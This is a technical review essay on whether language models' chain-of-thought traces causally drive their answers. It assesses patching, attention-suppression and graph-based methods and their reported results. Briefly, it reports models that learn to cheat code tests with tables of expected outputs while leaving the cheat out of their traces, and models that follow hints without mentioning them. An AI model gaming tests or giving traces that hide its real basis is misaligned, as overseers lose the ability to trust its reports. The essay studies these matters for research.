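A trace can be sufficient without being necessary. Anyone who reads the raspberry trace can tell that the answer is 187, but a model that worked out 187 from the question alone would not need the trace.

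To measure the direct route, they stop the answer tokens from attending to the prompt and compare the model's probabilities for the answer with the normal ones. Stopping the answer tokens from attending to the trace gives the corresponding measure of necessity. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A second pair of measures uses gradients. For each token t they calculate g_t, the sensitivity of the answer's loss to a small change in that token's input vector. Then:

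- Grad-DE = the sum of g_t over prompt tokens / the sum over all tokens
- Grad-Nec = the sum of g_t over trace tokens / the sum over all tokens

A high Grad-DE suggests that the answer depends directly on the prompt, and a high Grad-Nec that it depends on the trace.

None of these measures isolates the effect of the trace's written content. The trace tokens can still attend to the raspberry question when the answer tokens can't, so the network could multiply 6 by 20 again while processing the last equals sign and store the result there. The answer tokens would then read the result from that position. With the mask, this would count as information flowing through the trace, even if the written "120" had no effect on the answer.

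Jia and colleagues checked the measures on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence, and found that 89.4% of traces from Qwen3-8B did, compared with 54.3% of those from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the KL measure of necessity ranked the two models in the opposite order. This check is weak because a random ranking of two models would be correct half the time. It also uses acknowledgement of a hint as the standard of faithfulness, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute. Jia and colleagues describe their measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

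Their training experiments are more informative. They used ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same sampled responses and rewards, and changed only how these update the model's parameters. They did not reward the model for good scores on the measures. In the version that worked most consistently, CoT Gradient, only the positions in the trace contribute directly to the parameter update. Other versions block attention from the answer to the prompt during the update, block only the learning signal along that path, or disturb the prompt's activations so that the model learns to rely on them less.

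The first task was arithmetic with a suggested answer that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters increasingly followed wrong suggestions and seldom mentioned them. All four altered versions of the training made it mention them much more often. With CoT Gradient, it was also right more often when the suggestion was wrong. A model could learn to mention a suggestion without using the mention, however. Jia and colleagues tested for this by changing the suggested value in either the prompt or the trace and comparing how far each change shifted the answer. Ordinary training made the copy in the prompt increasingly dominant. With CoT Gradient and the two attention-based versions, the copy in the trace stayed about as influential as the one in the prompt, or more so.

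In the second task, models had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests they could see. All versions of the 4-billion-parameter model learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs, and their programs passed only about a third of the hidden tests. After ordinary training, the table almost never appeared in the trace. It appeared there much more often with CoT Gradient and two of the other versions, but they did not stop the cheating. In a third experiment, Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics problems without hints and received wrong hints only afterwards. It followed them about as often with CoT Gradient as with ordinary training. With CoT Gradient, about 90% of the traces that led to a hinted answer reflected the hint at least implicitly, while under ordinary training that rate fell as training went on.

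So training can move information from the direct route into the trace. These experiments follow one piece of information, such as a hint, and don't test which steps depend on which others.

### Moving trace activations into a run without a trace

Patches can also go the other way, from a run with a trace into one without. If an activation from the trace helps the model answer without the trace, it must carry something useful. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tried this on GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They had the model solve a problem with written steps and saved the activations of every trace token. Then they gave it the same problem and told it to state only the answer. They replaced the activation at one layer of this second prompt's last token with the activation of one trace token from the same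 layer, and let the model continue.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with written steps | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct with a direct answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Problems on which at least one patch gave the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row includes problems that the model got wrong with written steps, and Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the activations can contain enough information to solve a problem even when the trace fails. But in that row a problem counts as solved if any patch works, and a 150-token trace allows more than 2,000 patches. A single patch succeeded 18% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and layer. When they replaced the successful patches with random vectors of the same size, 20.7% still led to the correct answer.

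In many of the successful cases, the patch probably carried something like an instruction to reason step by step, and the model then solved the problem in the usual way. Although the prompt asked for the answer only, the patch often made the model write out its reasoning. In Llama, patches that led to full written reasoning gave the correct answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for patches that led to a bare answer. Activations from verbs succeeded more often (41.8%) than activations from the results of calculations (19.2%). Tokens from the first quarter of the trace, where the model has written few results or none, also did better than later ones.

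When Mehrafarin and colleagues allowed fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, the model could not do this. Patching in activations from the last quarter of the trace then succeeded on the most problems, but only after a search through at least 50 combinations of token and layer. Late activations can therefore carry an answer or something close to it, but not at a consistent token and layer.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, tested more directly whether such patches carry the content of a problem. Using Qwen2.5-0.5B and 32 simple word problems, they took the outputs of individual attention heads at trace tokens and patched them into a run without a trace, at the point where the model states its answer. Patching one head at a time had little effect, but patching a selected set of heads together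 moved the model's probabilities substantially towards those of the run with a trace. Patches from a different problem, with different numbers and people, also moved the probabilities in that direction, though less, while random activations did not. Some of the benefit of patching in trace activations therefore doesn't depend on the trace's content about the problem being solved.

Dura and colleagues also switched off the selected heads while the model wrote its steps. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to zero, compared with 37.5% when they switched off randomly chosen heads. But switching off the selected heads also made the model worse at plain sums such as "14 + 312 =", so these heads are not specific to written reasoning.

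### Patching single features

An activation mixes many kinds of information, so replacing a whole activation makes the result hard to interpret. Researchers can separate some of this information with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features in a large dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a kind of word.

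Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, tested two Pythia models on GSM8K problems by moving features from runs with chain-of-thought prompts into runs without them. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the log-probability of the correct answer. With one of their dictionaries, moving two features raised it by more than 3.2, which multiplies the probability by over 24. In the 70-million-parameter model, the same change had no reliable effect or lowered it. They conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes the reasoning of sufficiently large models more faithful.

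That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment tested. The "chain of thought" was three worked examples placed before the problem, and the patch changed one activation, in layer 2, at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any steps. Patching randomly chosen features also often worked better than patching the ones that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the useful information is spread across many features. But they trained a separate dictionary for each kind of prompt, so the same feature number may not stand for the same thing in both.

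Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used one dictionary for both runs and studied traces that the model had written. They ran five models on four datasets, once with a direct answer and once with a trace, and kept the questions on which the two answers agreed. At the position of the answer, they identified the features active in both runs. They then removed these shared features from the direct run:

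Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

Removing the shared features lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing the same number of features that were active in only one run. The drop was generally largest in the middle to late layers. The overlap between the two runs hardly predicted the size of the drop. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median drop 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An experimenter who only compares active features therefore learns little about which of them the answer depends on.

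Wang and colleagues interpret a large Δp as evidence of a faithful trace, but it is better evidence that the model reaches its answer in a similar way with and without a trace. If a model ignored its trace and worked from the question in both runs, the same features would be active both times, the answer would depend on them, and Δp would be high. Their checks suggest that the shared features do more than encode the answer, but the measure never changes anything in the trace, so it can't show whether the answer depends on a written step.

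### Predicting the answer after a patch

A drop in confidence is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Suppose patching all the activations of "6 × 20 = 120" lowers a model's confidence in the answer 187. The patch removes the number 120, but it also removes the sign that a multiplication has taken place, the cue that an addition comes next, and the general pattern of a worked solution. The model may have needed any of these. The drop shows that something at those positions mattered, and a control patch elsewhere shows that the damage was specific to them. Testing whether the model used the number requires an interchange intervention, which patches in activations for a different number and checks whether the answer changes as predicted.

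Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, did this with traces that the models wrote themselves. Each of their 250 problems lists facts about invented names, in the form "The r of X is Y", and asks the model to follow a chain of 2 to 6 of them. Because the names are invented, the model can't know the answer from its training. It has to write each intermediate name on its own line before giving the answer.

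Suppose a list says that the mentor of Blick is Grunkum and the rival of Grunkum is Tavel. (Apart from "Grunkum", the names here are made up for illustration.) Asked for the rival of the mentor of Blick, the model writes "Step 1: Grunkum", "Step 2: Tavel" and the answer, Tavel. The list also says that the rival of Dosk is Pelim, which has no bearing on the question as it stands. The test then has four stages:

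1. The experimenters change one fact, so that the mentor of Blick is now Dosk. They run the model on this altered list and find the tokens where it writes "Dosk" as its first step.
2. They save the activations of those tokens at one layer.
3. They return to the original list and run the model up to the end of "Step 1: Grunkum", putting the saved activations in place of those of "Grunkum".
4. They let the model continue and check its answer.

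If the model takes the first step from the patched activations, it should answer Pelim. If it goes back to the question, it should answer Tavel. Any other answer means that the patch has merely disrupted the computation. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane call a step "causally load-bearing" only if the predicted answer appears. Using only problems that the model had solved in the required format, they obtained these results for Qwen3-4B:

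| Change | Share of cases with the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Activations of the written step, layer 4 | 78.3% |
| Activations of the written step, layer 8 | 76.9% |
| The same activations placed at a random position, layer 8 | 11.3% |
| Activations of the fact in the prompt, with the whole trace written afresh | 83% |
| Patch after the model has given its answer | 0% |
| Text of the written step | 88.2% |

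Patching the original fact gives an upper limit, because it shows how often the method works when the model can rewrite everything that follows. Patching the written steps works about 93% as often (the paper gives 96%). In another control, the experimenters inserted a name that came from another problem and did not appear in the list. The model gave that name as its answer in 1–15% of cases, so it doesn't simply repeat whatever a patch contains.

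This is strong evidence that Qwen3-4B uses the content of its written steps on this task. The same model had a CoT Mediation Index of exactly zero on StrategyQA. The two results are compatible, because the StrategyQA steps came from the dataset and the model may have known the answers without them.

Editing the text produced the predicted answer more often than patching did. In matched cases, the model switched to the predicted answer only after the text edit in 111 cases and only after the patch in 14. The gap was 20.2 percentage points for chains of 2 facts and 6.6 points for chains of 6. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model depends on its steps. But a patch leaves the old word in the text and in the lower layers, where later tokens can still use it, so the two tests don't measure quite the same thing.

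The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its steps. Patches led to the predicted answer in 54.8% of cases overall, and the rate fell from 68.4% for chains of 2 facts to 29.7% for chains of 6. Qwen3-4B's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane say the smaller model's steps turn into narration as problems get harder.

There are two other possible reasons for the fall. First, the model still has to follow the rest of the chain correctly after a patch, and it solved only 120 of the 250 original problems in the required format. On the longest chains, it reached the predicted answer less than half the time even when the experimenters wrote the new name into the text, so some of the failures after patching are probably failed lookups. Second, when the last step is patched, the model only needs to copy the patched name, because that name is the predicted answer. The last step is half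 of the steps in a chain of 2 but only one in six in a chain of 6.

### Which earlier step the model reads

After Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patch a step, the model rewrites all the later steps. If the patched activations make it write "Pelim" in the next line, the new text can carry the change to the answer. The test shows that a step affects the next one, but not whether it also affects later steps directly. An experimenter would have to keep the text in between fixed to find that out.

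Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, replaced the activations of the written steps in solutions to small systems of equations. One problem is "A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3; A = ?". After three examples, the models solve it in a fixed format. They copy both equations, state that B = 4, copy the equation for A again, rewrite it with 4 in place of B, and finish with A = 6.

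They first used probes, small predictors trained to read a value from the activations, to find out when each value becomes available. Before the trace began, the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B recovered the final answer in 17.9% of cases and the intermediate value B in 50.5%. During the trace, recovery of both values reached 100%. Nine models from 3 to 34 billion parameters showed the same overall pattern. This counts against the idea that the model works out the answer before writing the steps, although a value may be present in a form that such a simple probe can't read.

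The researchers ran the model on a second problem of the same form, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4", and saved its activations. They divided the activations on the first problem into blocks, each covering one equation and four layers, and patched one block at a time with the saved activations. The text stayed fixed up to a chosen token, and the model wrote only that token. A patch succeeded if the token matched the one in the second problem. For example, a patch on "B = 4" would succeed if the model wrote 6 after "A = 2 +", because B is 6 in the second problem.

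In Qwen2.5-7B, patches succeeded only in the equation the model was writing, the last equation that stated the necessary calculation, or the last one that stated the value of the relevant variable. Kudo and colleagues call this a recency bias. Patching the original equation for B in the question had almost no effect on later steps, though it had a weak effect in some other model families.

One comparison bears directly on whether the network in the raspberry problem uses the written 120 or multiplies 6 by 20 again. When the model writes the 4 in "A = 2 + 4", it could take the value from "B = 4" or add 1 and 3 again. If it adds them again, patching the written "B = 1 + 3" should change the result. That patch had no strong effect, while patching "B = 4" did. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the model probably reads the stored result instead of recomputing it. Qwen2.5-7B relied on the written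 result even though it can solve 77.8% of problems of this type without writing any steps.

This is close to a test of individual arrows in the written graph, but a low success rate for the final answer doesn't rule out a direct arrow from "B = 4". Suppose "B = 4" did affect the final answer directly, and a patch there made the network add the first problem's 2 to the second problem's 6. The model would write 8, which would not count as a success because the second problem's answer is 7. Kudo and colleagues also recorded how often the output stayed the same, which is better evidence that an arrow is absent. The trace also restates each value shortly before the model needs it, so a model that simply favoured nearby equations would look much like one that followed the written graph.

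### Early layers and artificial tasks

When a patch produces the predicted answer, the interpretation depends on the layer. In the lowest layers, the activation at "Grunkum" mostly encodes which word is there. Replacing it with the activation of "Dosk" is then almost the same as changing the word itself, and the remaining layers process the new word as usual. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge this, so they use layer 8 of 36 as their main result instead of layer 4. But the rates at the two layers differ by only 1.4 points, and the effect is gone by layer 20. The results therefore don't show where the network switches from representing a word to representing the result of a step. Patching the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward network separately, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane suggest, could help locate this switch.

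The effect disappears in the upper layers because later tokens have already read the step from the lower and middle layers. By layer 20 they no longer depend on what is stored at the step's position, though the network may still be using the step.

The tasks also make a close match between text and computation more likely. With invented names, the model can't rely on prior knowledge, and the prompts in both experiments make it write every intermediate result in a set format. Looking up a name mainly requires copying and matching words, and Kudo and colleagues use only single-digit numbers. In an ordinary word problem, a model may combine several steps, leave some unwritten, or compute an approximate answer before it starts writing. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested only two models, both from the Qwen3 family, and say that natural reasoning in mathematics or programming may work differently.

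## Cutting attention along paths of a graph drawn from the text

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, and Kudo and colleagues, designed the dependencies between steps in their problems, so they knew them in advance. For ordinary mathematics problems, researchers first have to work out the written graph from the text. Saha and colleagues (2025) wrote an algorithm to do this in *KisMATH*. They used the resulting graphs to choose which parts of a trace to hide from a language model, and concluded that models "internally realize structures similar to" these graphs.

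### Turning a solution into a graph

The nodes of the graph are the mathematical expressions in the question, the trace and the answer. The algorithm compares expressions by turning each into a parse tree, a diagram of how its symbols combine. In the tree for "120 + 67 = 187", the equals sign is at the top. One branch leads to 187 and the other to a plus sign, which branches to 120 and 67. If two trees share a part, the algorithm joins their expressions with an edge. It searches backward from the answer, so a line that contributes nothing to the answer should stay out of the graph.

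If each equation in the raspberry trace counts as one expression, the search goes like this:

1. The answer is 187, which also occurs in "120 + 67 = 187". An arrow runs from this equation to the answer.
2. The equation also contains 120 and 67. The first occurs in "6 × 20 = 120" and the second in the question, so an arrow runs from each of these to the equation.
3. The remaining numbers, 6 and 20, both occur in the question. Two more arrows run from them to "6 × 20 = 120", and the search ends.

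The graph has five arrows and three paths from the question to the answer:

- 6 → "6 × 20 = 120" → "120 + 67 = 187" → 187
- 20 → "6 × 20 = 120" → "120 + 67 = 187" → 187
- 67 → "120 + 67 = 187" → 187

These are the same dependencies as in the graph drawn by hand at the start. The words around the equations, such as "raspberries in the clusters", are not part of the graph.

But two expressions can share a number or a variable without one depending on the other. In one of the GSM8K problems, James swims 10% faster than Jon in a triathlon, and Jon wins by 10 minutes. The solution adds 10 to Jon's total time of 170 minutes. Matching the number alone can't show whether this 10 is the percentage or the minutes. In a logarithm problem from the dataset, x occurs in most lines of the solution, but many of those lines don't depend directly on one another.

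The algorithm can also miss real dependencies. In one question, a friend gives "twice as many" beads, and the solution contains "2 × 20", but there is no 2 in the question to match. Saha and colleagues describe a similar problem in geometry, where a sentence may define O as the midpoint of a line without an equation. They removed geometry problems and problems that refer to diagrams. The extracted graph is therefore only an estimate of the dependencies in the text, and a mismatch with the network may come from an error in the extraction.

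The final dataset contains 1,671 problems with their graphs. Of these, 983 come from GSM8K and the rest from AIME and MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. Saha and colleagues compared the official GSM8K answers with those of OpenAI's model o3. After checking the disagreements, they removed nine ambiguous questions and corrected eleven wrong answers.

o3 also wrote the traces. Its instructions included five worked examples and required it to put each step on its own line, write every expression in a standard mathematical notation, and use no words inside formulas. This makes the solutions easy to parse, but also tidier than most traces. The experimenters then gave these solutions to fifteen open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and measured what answer each would give.

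The steps came from o3, not from any of the 15 models, and outside researchers can't inspect o3's activations. The experiments can therefore show how a model uses a solution written by another model, but not whether a model's own trace matches the computation that produced it.

### How attention suppression works

To hide part of the solution, Saha and colleagues use attention suppression, a method they take from Bogdan, Macar and colleagues. When the network processes token i, each attention head gives every earlier token j a score s_ij for how well it fits. The head then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

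α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The sum runs over all the tokens that token i can see. To hide a set of tokens S, the experimenter sets s_ij to minus infinity for every j in S. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the hidden tokens get no weight. If the other scores stay the same, the weight on each visible token becomes:

α′_ij = α_ij / (1 − Σ_k∈S α_ik)

The weights still add up to 1, so hiding one token increases the influence of the others. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to "120", 0.3 to "67" and 0.1 to the rest of the text. If the experimenter hides "120", the weight on "67" rises to 0.75 and the weight on the rest to 0.25. The head now passes on two and a half times as much from "67" as before.

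The choice of layers matters too. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) uses the same kind of intervention, which it calls "attention knockout", and notes that blocking attention between two positions at only one layer may be too late, because information may already have passed between them in earlier layers. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by blocking attention to a sentence in all layers and heads.

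Even then, the model may get the same information elsewhere. If an experimenter hides "6 × 20 = 120" from all later tokens, 120 is still visible in the next equation, and 6 and 20 are still visible in the question. The effect of a mask also depends on which tokens lose access. *CASE* (2026) uses a mask to improve faithfulness by stopping answer tokens from attending to the instruction. It includes a proof that the answer then has no direct dependence on the instruction once the activations of the trace are fixed. As with the masks of Jia and colleagues, those activations may still carry information that the trace tokens got from the instruction.

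Unlike an interchange intervention, suppressing attention doesn't supply a different value, so the graph can't be used to predict a specific new answer. The experimenter can only measure how much the output changes when the model can't attend to part of the text.

### Hiding all the mathematics

In their first test, Saha and colleagues suppressed all the reasoning nodes, meaning every expression in the trace that belongs to the graph. They measured the entropy of the model's answer:

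H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and p is the probability of each. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.06 if the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, and 0.69 if it gives each of them 50%.

Hiding reasoning nodes increased the entropy, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Saha and colleagues report strong mediation by these nodes in all 15 models. P-values this small rule out chance, but they partly reflect the large number of measurements, and they don't show what the models lost. Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer the model prefers. If a model went from being nearly certain of 187 to being nearly certain of 67, its entropy would barely change.

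A later version of the paper adds a more informative comparison. Saha and colleagues hid either the graph's expressions or everything else in the solution, and recorded how often the model's most likely first token of the answer changed. The table shows the results for five models and the average over all 15:

| Model | Mathematics hidden, GSM8K | Mathematics hidden, MATH500 | Mathematics hidden, AIME | Rest hidden, GSM8K | Rest hidden, MATH500 | Rest hidden, AIME |
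|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.5% | 68% | 78% | 69.8% | 63% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 43% | 33% | 1.9% | 39% | 39% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 39.0% | 25% | 13% | 0.7% | 20% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 91.5% | 28% | 22% | 1.3% | 18% | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 84.5% | 39% | 30% | 0.9% | 19% | 12% |
| Average of 15 models | 70.9% | 37.7% | 32.1% | 10.3% | 29.3% | 30.1% |

On GSM8K, hiding the mathematics changed the answer in 70.9% of cases on average, and hiding everything else changed it in 10.3%. The true rates may be higher, because some models split numbers into single digits, so an answer that changed from 187 to 120 would still have "1" as its first token.

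Copying could explain this contrast without any reasoning by the model. The last equation of the raspberry trace states the answer, 187, and the last equations in Saha and colleagues' example solutions state theirs. Hiding the mathematics therefore hides the answer, while hiding everything else leaves it visible. A model that ignored every earlier step and copied the last number in the solution would produce much the same results. The experiment shows that models use the mathematics in a supplied solution, but not that they use more of it than the last result.

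Some models also needed the equations less than average. Qwen 3 32B still gave the same first token on 61% of the GSM8K problems when all the graph's expressions were hidden. Some of these matches may be coincidences, particularly if only the first digit had to agree. In many of the others, the model had probably worked out the answer from the question. It may still use the written equations when it can see them, since it could then get the answer from either the question or the equations.

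The average gap shrinks on harder problems, from 60.6 percentage points on GSM8K to 8.5 on MATH500 and 2.0 on AIME. In six of the 15 models, hiding the words changed more AIME answers than hiding the mathematics did. If the graph contained what the models needed, hiding it should have had a larger effect on AIME than on GSM8K, because AIME problems are much harder to solve without written steps. Yet Qwen 3 32B kept the same first token on 87% of the AIME problems.

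The algorithm may have missed some expressions in these more complicated solutions, including ones that state the answer. That would explain why hiding the graph did less damage on the harder problems and hiding the rest did more. The models may also have remembered some answers, because the AIME problems are public and some date back to 1983. In either case, the graph doesn't isolate the information that the models use on these problems. The evidence that the graph's nodes play a special role comes almost entirely from grade-school arithmetic.

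### Hiding one path

In the second test, Saha and colleagues suppressed only the nodes on a single path from the question to the answer. The answer had higher entropy than in a run where the model could attend to everything, so the model was again less certain after the cut.

The raspberry example shows a problem with using this as a test of the graph's structure. All three paths pass through "120 + 67 = 187", so whichever path the experimenter cuts, the model can no longer attend to the written answer. The entropy would then rise even if the model had never used "6 × 20 = 120". Most of the other example solutions also end in a single equation that gives the answer, so the same problem is likely to affect much of the dataset.

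A control that hid random sets of tokens of the same length, ideally including the last equation in each set, would help to separate these effects. If cutting a real path did more damage than cutting a random set, the other nodes on the path would have to matter. The main text compares path cuts only with uncut runs. The appendix extends the results to the other sets of problems and compares mathematics with everything else, but it doesn't report cuts of random paths of equal length.

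*Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which uses attention knockouts to study how a model chooses between described options, explains why such controls are necessary. A knockout changes the network's computation but not its input, so the output may change merely because the computation was disturbed. The paper's experiments therefore include controls that block other kinds of connections in the same layers. In *KisMATH*, the comparison between hiding the mathematics and hiding the rest partly serves as a control for the first test, although the two sets of tokens may differ in size. The path test has no such comparison.

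### The dispute over unfamiliar states

In ordinary use, a model can attend to all the text that its design makes available, so it doesn't normally process a solution containing equations it can't attend to. Suppression may therefore be out-of-distribution, meaning that it puts the network into a state unlike any in training. The answer could then change because the network is malfunctioning, even if it doesn't normally use the hidden tokens.

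*KisMATH* quotes Bogdan and colleagues as if they had established that suppression "does not problematically induce out-of-distribution behavior". In *Thought Anchors*, the quoted sentence begins "This technique assumes", and Bogdan and colleagues say they must therefore check the results against another method, which has the model rewrite sentences instead of hiding them. The two methods agreed only modestly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. Bogdan and colleagues also list as a limitation that suppression "effectively requires the model to process out-of-distribution information".

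The check in *Thought Anchors* also offers limited support for the tests in *KisMATH*. Bogdan and colleagues hid one sentence at a time in 20 long traces from a single 14-billion-parameter model. Saha and colleagues hid whole sets of expressions in short solutions by o3, which removes a much larger share of the text. A method can rank sentences roughly correctly when it hides one at a time and still cause serious disruption when it hides every equation.

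*KisMATH*'s own results are better evidence on this question. When Saha and colleagues hid all the words and left the mathematics visible, the largest models changed their answers on only about 1% of GSM8K problems. So hiding many tokens at once doesn't generally stop these models from working, at least when the answer is still there to copy. But Gemma 3 1B changed its answer on 69.8% of the problems. Hiding almost anything seems to disrupt that model, so we can learn little from the effect of hiding the mathematics.

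An intervention can also alter the computation without causing an obvious failure. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that several common interventions produce activations outside a network's normal range. Some of these changes are harmless, but others activate "hidden pathways" that influence the output. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason. A model with suppressed attention might reach a sensible answer by a route it doesn't normally use. For example, Qwen 3 32B may work out some answers from the question only when it can't read them in the solution.

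### Ranking the graph's paths by probability

Their third test leaves attention alone. The models read each solution normally, and Saha and colleagues calculated how probable each model found the expressions along a path:

P(path) = P(node 1 | all earlier text) × P(node 2 | all earlier text) × … × P(last node | all earlier text)

A node's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For the raspberry path that starts from 6, the calculation multiplies the probability of "6 × 20 = 120" by the probability of "120 + 67 = 187", each given everything written before it.

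To judge whether the result was high, they drew M random "paths", each consisting of the same number of tokens from elsewhere in the solution. The rank of a real path is the share of random ones that it beats:

rank = (number of random paths with a lower probability) / M

A large share of the real paths beat every random path, which put them at the 100th percentile. This peak appeared for every model on all three problem sets, except for Llama 3.3 70B on AIME. Saha and colleagues take it as a hint that the solutions implicitly contain a structure like their graphs.

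On 100 AIME samples, the average log-probability of a path was −0.0098 for Qwen 3 32B and −1.76 for DeepSeek R1 32B, or probabilities of about 99% and 17%. Saha and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's lower figure partly to legitimate choices, such as what to call a variable or which part of a problem to solve first. They also suggest that this uncertainty helps DeepSeek explore more solutions, and report that its lead over Qwen grows with the number of attempts, but in their results the lead was about three points with both one attempt and ten. DeepSeek solved 71.6% of the problems with one attempt and 90% with ten, compared with 68.6% and 87% for Qwen.

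The high ranks have a simpler explanation. The real paths consist of mathematical expressions, while the random ones can include ordinary words, which are often harder to predict. Only one continuation of "6 × 20 =" is correct, but a model might start a sentence with "so", "then", "next" or "wait". *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. Parts of mathematical expressions were among the tokens with the lowest entropy, and connecting words such as "however" and "because" were among those with the highest. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found the same pattern in another collection of over a million tokens.

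This bias could be large. In the data of Wang, Yu and colleagues, 20% of tokens had an entropy above 0.672, and over half had an entropy below 0.01. If ten tokens were drawn at random from such a text, the chance of including at least one from the uncertain fifth would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A single improbable token lowers the whole product, so a path of ten highly predictable tokens would have a higher product than most random paths, even if its expressions were unrelated. The proportions in o3's compact solutions are probably different, but the comparison has the same bias.

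A fairer control would compare the real paths with sets of expressions from the same solution that the graph doesn't connect. This would hold the type of token constant and vary only the connections.

Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't give the exact probability of moving from one node to the next, because that would require averaging over all the possible text in between. A more important limitation here is that each probability depends on all the earlier text, so a high probability for "120" at the start of the second equation doesn't show whether the model read the number from the first equation or calculated it again.

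### Nodes without arrows

Redrawing the arrows in a graph at random, while keeping all its expressions, would not change the result of the first test, because Saha and colleagues hide every node regardless of how the arrows connect them. In the other two tests, the arrows only determine which nodes are grouped together. For a given set of nodes, neither the effect of hiding them nor the product of their probabilities depends on the arrows. To test the arrows, Saha and colleagues would have needed to compare connected sets of expressions with unconnected ones, which their controls don't do.

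The inference that models "internally realize" similar structures therefore goes well beyond the evidence. A much simpler process could produce most of the results. A model might work out the right-hand side of each equation from its left-hand side, repeat numbers that have appeared recently, and copy the last result as its answer. Its predictions would become uncertain if it couldn't attend to the mathematics, or to a path that included the last equation, and it would predict most of the expressions easily. But it wouldn't need to represent that the total depends on the number of raspberries in the clusters.

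Saha and colleagues also argue that if the nodes had no indirect effect on the answer, that would mean language models do not reason. This standard is too strict, because a model could do both calculations while it is still processing the question.

To test one arrow directly, an experimenter would hide "6 × 20 = 120" only from the tokens of the second equation and measure how much the probability of writing "120" there falls. As a control, the experimenter would hide an unrelated expression of the same length from the same tokens. A larger fall in the first case would show that the second equation depends on the first, even with 6 and 20 still visible in the question. Repeating this for every pair of steps would produce a map of dependencies within the network, which could be compared with the graph drawn from the text.

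## Measuring which sentences depend on which

Mapping dependencies requires a score for every pair of steps. Bogdan and colleagues computed such scores for a reasoning model's long traces, treating each sentence as a step. If hiding or replacing sentence 12 strongly affects sentence 43, the map has an arrow from 12 to 43. Researchers can compare this internal graph, which comes from the model's behaviour, with a graph drawn from the text.

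The experiment used one correct and one incorrect trace from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B for each of ten MATH problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time. The average trace had 144 sentences, or about 10,300 pairs of sentences. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories. Calculations made up 33% of them, recalled facts 20%, plans 16%, and expressions of uncertainty (including decisions to go back and try something else) 14%.

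### Resampling from a sentence

To measure how much a sentence matters for the answer, Bogdan and colleagues deleted it along with everything after it, and had the model continue 100 times from that point. They did the same with the sentence left in place, and compared the two sets of final answers using the KL divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a))

Here P(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a without the original sentence, and Q(a) is the share with it. Suppose the model gives the right answer 50% of the time without the sentence and 90% of the time with it, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The score is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The score counts only replacements that differ in meaning from the original sentence, because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again, which makes the comparison uninformative.

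Under resampling, plans and expressions of uncertainty scored higher than calculations. When the researchers instead cut off the trace after each sentence and demanded an immediate answer, as Lanham and colleagues had done, calculations mattered most. One problem shows why the two tests disagree. The task is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal, which eventually leads to the right answer, 19. Accuracy rises sharply at that sentence under resampling, but not when the model has to answer immediately, because it hasn't yet carried out the plan.

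Resampling may understate the importance of calculations relative to plans. A model could easily have written a different plan, but after "6 × 20 =" it almost always writes 120. This leaves few replacements with a different meaning, and Bogdan and colleagues say that the estimates become unreliable when there are fewer than about ten. A calculation may score low only because the earlier plan made it inevitable, even if later steps use its result.

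The same continuations give a score for each pair of sentences:

importance(i → j) = P(j appears, with i kept) − P(j appears, with i replaced)

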